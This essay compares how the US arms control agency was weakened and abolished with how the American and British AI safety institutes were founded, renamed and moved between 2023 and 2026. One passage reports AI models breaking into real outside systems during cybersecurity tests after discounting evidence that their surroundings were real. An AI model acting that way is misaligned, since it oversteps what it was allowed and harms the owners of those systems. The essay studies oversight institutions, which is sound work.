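# Making AI Safety Institutes Last: Lessons from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

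## The arms control agency, the AI institutes and what it means for one to last

Governments sometimes create a small organisation to deal with a single risk. The United States did this for weapons in 1961, when Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). In 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to deal with advanced artificial intelligence. Leaders usually create such bodies when they are worried, and worry fades faster than most risks do. Which choices help such a body survive the years when few leaders care about its risk?

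Those years are a *lull in concern*, a period in which leaders and the public give a risk little attention, whether or not the risk has fallen. Closing the body is reasonable if the danger has gone, but people living through a lull often can't tell whether it has gone or people have just lost interest in it.

The comparison is uneven because ACDA's entire 38-year history is on record, including its end, while the two AI institutes are three years old.

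### Three small bodies

The *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) gave ACDA four main jobs: research to support policy, management of American participation in international negotiations, public information, and verification (the American part in any system for checking that countries keep their agreements). Its Director, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent, was the principal adviser on arms control to both the President and the Secretary of State. ACDA was a separate agency, but its Director worked under the Secretary of State's direction, and Congress expected it to rely on the State Department for administrative services. Congress also barred any step that would oblige the country to cut its forces without a treaty or a further law. By ACDA's last full year, its work ranged from limits on strategic nuclear arms to the ban on chemical weapons and the international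 arms trade, according to the U.S. Government Manual's *United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1998). Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* reported that the agency had about 250 employees when it closed.

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's duties: writing guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with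 developers, and leading unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The institute also examines foreign systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

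The UK institute does similar work on a larger scale. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. It focuses on serious AI risks with security implications. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. The institute's scientists test models before release, run experiments (including a large study of how AI systems persuade people) and build tools for other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's (2026) broadly favourable assessment, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting strong technical staff to government despite paying less than the private sector.

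Neither institute can license a model or forbid its sale. The Associated Press story contrasts them with the US car safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards. The AI institutes do the testing, but what happens next depends on whether someone with power, in government or at a company, pays attention. ACDA was in much the same position, since it could advise and negotiate but others made the decisions.

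The main dates are these:

- 26 September 1961: creation of ACDA
- 1 April 1999: abolition of ACDA
- November 2023: founding of both AI institutes
- February and June 2025: new names for the UK institute, then the US institute
- July and autumn 2026: new parent department for the UK institute, third name for the US institute

The founding month given for the American institute comes from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, which says the institute was announced at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that month.

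### What a model evaluation is

A *model evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers start with a question, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. They write or borrow tasks that stand in for that ability and run the model on them under fixed conditions, such as which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. They then score the answers and compare the score with those of other models or people.

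A benchmark is a reusable set of tasks with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which Scale AI produced with the US institute to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. Another kind of evaluation measures "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model. In the simplest version, one group attempts a task with the model's help and a second group without it. NIST has published a draft guide to evaluating uplift and is accepting public comments until February 2027.

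The results are usually comparisons rather than verdicts of safe or unsafe. For example, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap gives ministers a rough idea of how long the government has after a dangerous skill appears in a company-controlled model before it appears in one that nobody controls.

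Whether a model is open or closed also determines who can test it. The US institute needed no company's permission to assess GLM-5.2 once the Chinese developer Z.ai had released it in June 2026. A government can get access to a closed model as a customer after the launch, but by then the public has it too. Testing can still change the product only if it happens before release, which requires the developer's permission, so the institutes negotiate with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements between the US institute and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release.

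Companies can withhold their models from the UK institute because it has no legal power to make a developer hand one over, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. In autumn 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October the British AI minister confirmed, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The institute kept its staff and budget during those 17 days, but it couldn't do the most valuable part of its job on the newest models.

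Like the AI institutes, ACDA depended on others for information, but it relied mostly on other parts of the government, while the most important material for the institutes belongs to private firms. Congress partly addressed ACDA's dependence in its founding law, which allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to share secret nuclear data with ACDA staff who had passed security checks.

### Founding, housing and absorbing a body

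Four terms describe how a body like this comes into being, where it lives and how it can disappear.

In an *executive creation*, a president, minister or department decides to set up a body. A successor can undo that decision alone, without a vote in the legislature. The US institute was created this way. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June 2026 that a committee of the House of Representatives had approved a bill to put the institute into law. By then, the institute had existed for more than two years without such a law.

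*Statutory grounding* means that a law establishes the body or its duties, so that ending them lawfully requires another law. ACDA had this from its first day, because the 1961 Act named the agency, its Director, its functions and its place beside the Secretary of State. Koplow's *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* describes the whole law as an attempt to "entrench" arms control in national security policy. Such a law has limits. Congress could make the Director the President's principal adviser, but it couldn't require a President to follow the Director's advice.

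A *parent department* is the larger ministry or department that houses a body and controls its staff, budget or access to leaders. The UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the transfer. A body's formal parent does not always give it instructions. The US institute belongs to Commerce, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there.

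*Absorption* happens when a body loses its separate standing and its work passes to a parent department. ACDA ended this way. The provisions now in the U.S. Code's *Abolition of United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* abolish the agency, transfer all its functions to the Secretary of State, and redirect nearly all references to ACDA in older laws and documents to the State Department. Absorption differs from ending the work because the duties continue, at least on paper, under people who also have other duties.

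### Four ways to last

*Durability* means lasting through a change of government or a fall in concern. Whether ACDA lasted depends on which part of it is meant, because four parts can survive or end separately.

One thing that can last is the organisation itself, with its own head, staff and budget line. This kind of survival is the easiest to check but probably the least informative, because a government can keep an office open and give it nothing to do.

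Another is the set of functions, which may continue under a new name or in a new building. A small American example is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, a group of agencies that test models together. The US AI Safety Institute launched it in November 2024, and it continued after the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as CAISI. By May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

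An independent voice is the ability to put findings, including unwelcome ones, before leaders and the public without a superior softening them first. A body can lose this ability even if every job in it continues. ACDA's Director advised the President privately, and the agency published an annual report and yearly figures on world military spending.

Finally, *revivability* is how quickly a neglected body can return to full strength when leaders want it to. It matters most at the end of a lull, when something has gone wrong and a government wants answers within weeks.

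The three bodies come out differently on each count.

| | Organisation | Functions | Independent voice | Revivability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDA | Ended in 1999 | Passed to the State Department | No separate adviser to the President | A separate agency would need a new law |
| US institute | Alive, third name | Testing and guidance continue | In doubt | Untested; small budget, no permanent head |
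| UK institute | Alive, new name and parent | Testing continues after a gap in access | Present, not severely tested | Untested |

The entries on voice are the most open to argument. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US institute had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. It also cited two unnamed former officials as saying that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Yet NIST has kept issuing guidance under the CAISSI name, including the draft on uplift and practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. Both can be true if the institute stopped publishing reports on how particular systems perform but continued to give general advice on method. That would still be a real loss of voice, because a bad result for a named product embarrasses people in a way that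 general advice rarely does.

The most recent evidence on the UK institute points the other way. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote directly to the head of government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and the Prime Minister's Office published the letter the next day. This shows that the institute has a public channel to the prime minister, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen to a finding that a prime minister did not want to hear.

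Revivability is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because nobody sees it until someone tries to revive the institution. It depends partly on good records. ACDA kept no central filing system, and the National Archives' *Records of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (RG 383)* advises researchers to use old telephone books and organisation manuals to work out which office handled their subject. Anyone rebuilding the agency from its papers would have to begin the same way. The UK institute has an advantage here because Inspect, its software for running evaluations, is open source and several other national institutes, including the American one, already use it. The software would therefore remain usable if the institute closed. It would be harder to get back the people who know how to design a good test, and the companies' willingness to let them in.

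## How the arms control agency was weakened and abolished, 1973 to 1999

Under the 1961 Act, only Congress could abolish ACDA, but presidents could still weaken it. Between 1973 and 1997, presidents requested less money for it, left its senior posts empty and gave its negotiations to another department.

### The 1973 cut

ACDA suffered its first serious setback just after one of its biggest successes, the SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed them in 1972, limiting missile defences and, for five years, restraining the building of offensive missiles. ACDA's Director, Gerard Smith, had led the American negotiators. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, criticised the agreements. He thought ACDA had a selfish interest in reaching deals and shouldn't be in charge of negotiating them.

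After President Nixon's re-election, the White House cut the agency's budget by about 30 per cent. *Arms Control Agency* (Carter, 1973), a news article in *Science*, put the fall at $10 million to $6.6 million. Spending on outside research was to drop by three-quarters. The White House also forced out many of the senior staff, asked every member of the agency's advisory committee to resign, and chose a career diplomat from outside ACDA to lead the next round of Soviet talks. *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham, 2008), Senate testimony by the agency's long-time general counsel, recalled that Nixon's press secretary now called ACDA "a research and staffing agency". William Foster, its first Director, told *Science*: "I think they are trying to abolish it, by indirection."

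The final cut may have been smaller than the White House announced. In *Efforts To Improve Management Practices And Increase Resources* (1984), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, put ACDA's 1974 funding at about $8 million and found that its authorised permanent staff fell from 189 in fiscal year 1969 to 156 in 1974.

The 1961 Act gave ACDA little protection because the White House could weaken the agency without changing the law. The Act gave ACDA "primary responsibility" for arms control, but the President still chose his own negotiators. Luther Carter concluded that Congress could probably do nothing if Nixon was determined to keep the agency out of that role.

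### Directors who opposed the mission

The next Director, Fred Iklé, rebuilt the agency in the mid-1970s, and by the end of the decade it had 199 authorised posts. In 1975 Congress also made the Director the principal arms control adviser to the National Security Council, where the President meets senior ministers and military advisers.

The gains did not last. By fiscal year 1983 the number of posts had fallen to 154, the lowest since the agency's first year of operation. For much of that year about 30 per cent of its top management jobs were vacant or filled by acting officials. Meanwhile the workload was growing, with new talks under way on long-range and intermediate-range nuclear weapons. ACDA's bureaus told GAO that they had trouble staffing the delegations.

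ACDA had also once chaired some of the interagency groups where departments settled policy before it reached the President, but it began losing the chairs in 1969. When the auditors visited in 1983, it sat on more than 20 groups and chaired none. Some of its officials thought this mattered little, since ACDA analysts still wrote most of the draft papers in certain key working groups. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the situation came close to breaking the law.

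Congress was still willing to defend the agency. In 1983 it required the Director to attend National Security Council meetings that touched on arms control. It then authorised $20.9 million for 1984, more than the $16.4 million the administration had first requested. ACDA soon became co-chair of two of the groups.

Congress could not ensure that ACDA's Director believed in the job. During the Reagan years the agency's directors were "as often opponents as advocates of ...", according to *'Not with a bang but a whimper'*, an editorial by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control. Krepon, a former ACDA official, recalls in his short history *ACDA* that in the early Reagan years the agency usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to stop agreements, against State Department officials who wanted to make them. The Director still had a guaranteed place in policy discussions,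 but this now added a voice against arms control.

The Reagan and first Bush administrations still concluded several large arms control treaties, but State Department officials did much of the work. As the Soviet Union collapsed, Secretary of State James Baker and a few senior colleagues worked directly with the President and bypassed the rest of the bureaucracy, including ACDA. Their success weakened the argument that the country needed a separate arms control agency.

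### The reviews of 1992 and 1993

Two assessments appeared in December 1992, a month before Bill Clinton took office. One was *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992), a study dated 13 December from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. It traced the agency's decline back about 14 years, to the Carter administration. By 1992 most arms control ambassadors belonged to the State Department, and ACDA was starting to lose its role in "backstopping", or supporting negotiators from Washington. Experienced staff had left, often for other parts of government, and foreign governments increasingly took serious business elsewhere.

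The other assessment came from the State Department's inspector general. *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Tierney, 1995) quotes its finding that ACDA "has lost ground to other agencies in recent years". The inspector general had interviewed hundreds of experts and found no consensus on whether a separate agency should exist. Even so, the report recommended reviving ACDA and restructuring it around highly technical work, such as dismantling the former Soviet nuclear arsenal.

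The State Department wanted to absorb ACDA. A planning study called "State 2000", which the department adopted in 1993, proposed dismantling the agency and putting its assets under one of State's under secretaries. Ambassador Stephen Ledogar described the plan in an interview for ADST, an oral-history project for American diplomats. On 9 April 1993, Clinton issued *Presidential Review Directive/NSC-25*, which ordered a review by all the departments concerned.

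In earlier fights Congress had treated the agency as its own creation and protected it. By 1993 that support had weakened, which Graham attributed to the end of the Cold War and a general loss of interest in international issues. This time other departments saved ACDA. The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Energy Department argued for keeping it independent and making it stronger. The White House, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's office were neutral but friendly, and only the State Department dissented. On 3 July Clinton decided to "strengthen and revitalize" the agency, as he later told Congress in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report* (Clinton 1994).

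Clinton was slow to act on the decision. The new Director, John Holum, did not take office until December 1993, almost 11 months into the administration. Krepon attributes the delay to deference to the State Department, and says the White House did nothing to strengthen Holum's position. The Arms Control Association also accuses the administration of leaving senior posts unfilled and keeping ACDA out of key policy meetings. The review had gone in the agency's favor, but the agency entered the next dispute without the people and access it needed.

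### The Helms plan and the chemical weapons treaty

In November 1994 the Republicans won control of Congress, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He regarded ACDA as a Cold War relic. On 15 March 1995 he proposed abolishing it, along with the Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid, and the US Information Agency (USIA), which ran cultural exchanges and broadcasting. The State Department would take over their work.

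Shortly before Helms made his proposal, State Department officials had proposed a similar merger as part of Vice President Gore's programme to "reinvent" government, and Gore had rejected it in February. The administration fought Helms for the next year, and Senate Democrats blocked debate on his bill. In July 1995 Clinton told Congress that two reviews had convinced him that sound policy "requires an independent, specialized, and technically competent" agency (Clinton (1995), *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report*). House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a compromise that would require the President to abolish one of the three agencies but let him choose which. Clinton vetoed it on 12 April 1996, and the House could not override the veto.

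The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, changed the bargaining. ACDA had led the American government's work on the treaty, which would enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the Senate approved it in time, the country would be an original party and could help shape the inspection system. Helms opposed the treaty and had kept it in his committee for months.

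In December 1996 the White House told Holum that ACDA's "independent box" on the organisation chart had to disappear. Holum asked his closest advisers whether to negotiate or fight, and they all chose to negotiate. As Graham tells it, they saw opposition in Congress, no support in the executive branch and little interest among outside groups. By early 1997 all four of the agency's assistant directors had left. Their successors would need Senate confirmation, and Holum wrote in *Looking Back* that Helms would "simply sit on ACDA appointments". Congress had required confirmation for senior posts partly to give them standing, but the requirement also allowed a hostile chairman to keep them empty. Holum kept the option of staying independent as a last resort while he negotiated terms meant to preserve a separate arms control voice inside the State Department.

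In the public part of the deal, the Senate agreed on 17 April 1997 to bring the treaty to a vote, and the White House announced the next day that ACDA and USIA would merge into the State Department. On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions.

Sources differ on whether this was an explicit trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* (1998), written by Congress's own research staff, says that nobody had formally linked the issues and that officials called the timing a coincidence, though many close observers believed Clinton had to give ground on the merger to get a vote on the treaty. Other evidence is much more direct. Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997) reported on the day of the announcement that Helms had said he would block the treaty unless the administration reorganised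 the foreign affairs agencies. Dean Rust, a 25-year veteran of ACDA who worked on the merger, told ADST that the White House "cut" the deal to get Helms to let the treaty reach the Senate floor. Graham, Ledogar and Krepon give the same account. All four had ties to the agency, but their accounts fit what Helms was publicly demanding at the time.

The merger still needed a new law, which took another 18 months. Few members of Congress were defending the agency by then. Most of the delay came from an unrelated dispute over abortion restrictions on international family planning money, because House leaders had attached the restrictions to the same bill. The Senate passed that bill by 51 votes to 49 in April 1998, and Clinton promised to veto it. Congress then moved the merger provisions into a huge spending bill, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998, the same day he vetoed the original bill.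 The need for legislation had delayed the agency's abolition but hadn't led to a debate on whether the country still needed the agency.

By then Holum had been both Director of ACDA and acting under secretary at the State Department since December 1997, so the agency no longer had a head of its own. ACDA legally ended on 1 April 1999, the date in the U.S. Code. Some later accounts are less precise. Holum, in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, puts the merger in "late 1999", perhaps because the deadline for USIA was 1 October.

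### Was abolition a good idea?

John Tierney of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made the most direct case for abolition in February 1995. He had been a special assistant at ACDA from 1981 to 1993. He argued that the existing treaties would take decades to carry out and that so little remained to negotiate that a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year was not justified. He also wrote that arms control was one of several means of protecting the country, so the government should not pay an agency to promote it as the preferred one. He credited Reagan's military build-up with bringing the Soviet Union back to negotiations.

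Tierney wanted to divide the agency's work among existing departments. The State Department would negotiate, the Defense Department would carry out existing treaties, and the Energy Department would handle nuclear testing and other technical matters. But he also proposed two independent commissions, one on verification and one on the spread of weapons, because he thought they would be free of the biases of ordinary departments. This concedes a good deal to those who wanted to keep the agency, because if departments judge treaty compliance badly when their other interests are at stake, someone outside them has to judge it. His institute, the Heritage Foundation, had also changed its view of the State Department. Its earlier paper *The State Department and Arms Control* advised the first President Bush to limit the department's influence on arms control policy.

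The Clinton administration made a different argument in 1997. In *Reinventing STATE, ACDA, USIA and AID* (1997), the White House promised to end "bureaucracies originally designed for the Cold War" and make arms control central to foreign policy. Supporters expected fewer duplicate press and administrative offices and fewer rival advisers to the President. The savings from ACDA could not have been large, since its $41.5 million budget was less than 1 per cent of the State Department's. Rust, who did the planning, found very little overlap between ACDA and the State Department.

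Better access to State Department officials was a more solid benefit of the merger. Rust preferred an independent agency, but he found that these officials listened to him more once he was a colleague. Before the merger, he often had to persuade an intermediary, who then had to persuade the official responsible for the country concerned. He also pointed out that human rights and drugs had no agencies of their own. Ledogar called the choice between independence and merger "a close call" and favored independence only around the time the agency dissolved.

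The reformers at the Stimson Center accepted most of the criticism of ACDA. They described it as "a shadow of its former self" but expected the alternatives to be worse. Other departments had poor records on stopping the spread of weapons and on carrying out treaties, the two tasks that would matter most after the Cold War. State, Defense and Commerce had also neglected export controls and limits on conventional arms sales. The Center doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been ready for signature without ACDA's prodding and technical knowledge. It wanted the new administration to rebuild the agency around stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

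The agency's record over the next four years supports the reformers more than Tierney. In 1993 it won an extension of the American moratorium on nuclear tests, after a long time as the only part of the government that supported one. Three months after Tierney's paper appeared, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely, with ACDA leading the American effort. The treaty's original term was running out, and Holum believed that if the members had extended it only temporarily, they would never have agreed to another extension. In 1996, less than two years after Tierney claimed that too little remained to negotiate, negotiators completed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, where ACDA had also led the American effort.

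These successes show that ACDA had not become useless by the time the White House gave it up, but they don't settle the argument. Tierney himself expected the spread of weapons to become a main concern, and a strong bureau inside the State Department might have won the same extension. The United States had still not ratified the test ban when Holum wrote about it in 2013.

### Why it ended when it did

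The end of the Cold War gave the abolitionists their best argument and reduced the agency's support in Congress. But it can explain only part of the decline, because ACDA started losing committee chairs in 1969 and lost its budget and negotiators in 1973, when the US and the Soviet Union were still nuclear rivals. It also didn't make abolition inevitable, since Clinton reviewed the agency after the Soviet Union collapsed and decided to keep it.

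The 1994 elections mattered more directly, since they put Helms in charge of the agency's legislation and appointments. But a Republican Congress failed to abolish ACDA in 1995 and 1996, when Clinton was willing to resist. The chemical weapons treaty best explains why Clinton changed his mind, because it gave Helms control over something that Clinton wanted more than he wanted ACDA. Even without the treaty, the agency might not have lasted much longer. The Congressional Research Service reported that many observers had expected a White House merger plan since late 1996, partly because officials feared that Congress would otherwise impose a worse one.

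The State Department's long campaign made the concession easier. Both of Clinton's Secretaries of State, Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright, wanted the merger, according to the Arms Control Association, which called ACDA "an easy sacrifice". A president who gives up an agency normally has to overrule the senior official in that field, but the Secretary of State stood to gain from this merger.

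ACDA and USAID faced the same chairman, elections and treaty deadline, so these don't explain why Helms succeeded in abolishing ACDA but not USAID. Bruce Gregory, who served on the government's advisory commission on public diplomacy, told ADST that the two agencies were Helms's main targets. Yet USAID stayed a separate agency, under closer control by the Secretary of State. It was far bigger, with about 7,800 staff to ACDA's 250, and it defended itself more effectively. ACDA was probably more vulnerable because it had been losing posts and influence for years. Money was not its main problem by then, since its 1995 budget was almost three times what Congress had authorised for 1984. By early 1996, before the treaty became part of the bargaining, Congress had already passed a bill telling the President to pick one of the three agencies to abolish, and most people assumed he would pick ACDA.

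## How the American and British AI institutes were recast, 2023 to 2026

Abolishing ACDA required an act of Congress. Neither AI institute has that protection. Between 2023 and 2026, presidents, prime ministers and ministers founded, renamed and moved the institutes without legislation, and several of these changes took little more than a press release.

| Date | Change | Who decided | Instrument |
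|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Britain sets up an AI taskforce | Rishi Sunak's government | Announcement |
| 30 October 2023 | US order on safe AI | President Biden | Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute founded inside NIST | Commerce Department | Announcement |
| November 2023 | British taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | Prime Minister Sunak | Announcement |
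| 20 January 2025 | Biden's order revoked | President Trump | Executive order |
| 14 February 2025 | UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Technology Secretary Peter Kyle | Speech and press release |
| 3 June 2025 | US institute becomes CAISI | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Press statement |
| 2 June 2026 | Voluntary testing of US models before release | President Trump | Executive Order 14409 |
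| July 2026 | UK institute moves to the Cabinet Office | The Prime Minister | Government announcement |
| 29 September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" replaces "AI" in US government usage; CAISI soon becomes CAISSI | President Trump | Executive order |

### Two foundings

Britain moved first, in April 2023, when Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The taskforce hired researchers and began testing models. Sunak turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in November.

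The American institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, which the legal database Counsel Stack dates to 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Biden's order assigned NIST work on testing and guidelines, and the Commerce Department set up the institute to do it. NIST (2024) described the institute's job as developing "the testing, evaluations and guidelines" for safe AI innovation. Because the order did not create the institute, revoking the order would not automatically close it.

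Elizabeth Kelly became the American institute's first director in February 2024. In August the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and by December its consortium of outside organisations had more than 280 members, according to EA Crux Project.

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, the institute launched and chaired the interagency testing taskforce. The first members included the Departments of Defense, Energy (with ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST listed nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks among the subjects they would test together. The taskforce gave a small office working partners in much larger departments just before a hostile administration took office, though it's hard to say how much that helped in 2025.

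### New names in 2025

The British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. The British minister promised that the institute's work would stay the same, while the American one promised a break with the past.

Labour had won the British general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris, and said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament, in a written statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. The work did change slightly, as Kyle added a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory.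 But Hogarth, who was still chair and had served under both parties, supported Kyle's account, saying in the UK government press release that the institute had focused on security "from the start".

The American institute had a harder few months. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a second order, in which he directed his advisers on science, AI and national security to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an AI action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). Kelly left in early February. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 recent recruits, some of them at the institute, and that nobody from the institute would join the American delegation in Paris.

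On 3 June, Lutnick announced in a press release that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security and said they would no longer limit innovators. The new mission gave more weight to competition with other countries, but the institute stayed inside NIST, kept its voluntary agreements with developers, and continued testing models for dangerous abilities.

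Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, argues that the American renaming was more than cosmetic because it moved the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. That is a fair reading of what Lutnick said, but it fits less well with the work the institute's staff did over the following year.

### What carried on

The testing taskforce grew. The agreements with developers survived, but the government renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations.

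Some of the work was new. NIST lists an agreement under which the institute would help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase. The institute also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and published guidance on the statistics of model evaluation.

International work continued too. The American and British institutes ran a joint exercise after both had changed their names. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, also dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and its members continued to compare methods.

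This is reasonably good evidence that the American institute's functions survived its first change of president. However, most of it comes from the institute's parent body, and a count of evaluations doesn't show whether anyone acted on the results. The administration in 2025 also had a use for unfavorable findings about Chinese models, even though it had little interest in AI safety. Several of the institute's best-known evaluations in this period concerned such models. For example, it concluded that DeepSeek's model lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported.

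### Why concern returned in 2026

The hacking ability of AI models led to the change. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at breaking into software. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own systems. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them.

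The Trump administration had promised to avoid security rules that might slow AI down. In *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI*, an employers' association told its members that the administration changed course because models such as Mythos raised the risk of large cyber-attacks and threats to infrastructure. The association added that the midterm elections in November may have played a part.

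The institute benefited quickly. In May it signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, just as news broke that the White House was considering an order on testing models before release. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the agreements and called the institute "the right institutional home" for the work. Industries rarely speak so warmly of the office that tests their products, but the institute could not block a release, and most companies prefer one point of contact to several.

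Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In its own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

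In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration had not said how it would check compliance, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. The lull in concern had clearly ended by then, as the same story described growing public anxiety about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

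### The June 2026 order

Trump's main response to the new hacking abilities was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The White House published it on 2 June 2026, before the summer's break-ins came to light. Much of the order concerns defending government networks, but its third section deals with testing new models.

Government agencies write classified tests of hacking ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models cross it and are therefore "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask whether a model still under development is likely to qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", outside organisations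 that get early access so they can strengthen their defences. The government helps choose these partners.

All of this is voluntary. Trump's order rules out using the section to create a licensing requirement, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) contrasts this with what it calls Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in practice. The export-control power belonged to Commerce, the institute's parent department, and the institute had no comparable power.

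The order never mentions the institute, though it is often treated as the moment when the institute regained official favour. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the process within 60 days, in consultation with several others, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The new tests are classified, whereas the institute's own remit covers unclassified ones. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

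Even so, Reuters reported in October that the institute "plays a role" in the framework for testing models before deployment. It probably has this role more because of its agreements with developers and its experience running tests than because of the order. The size of the role is hard to judge because the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, according to The Information.

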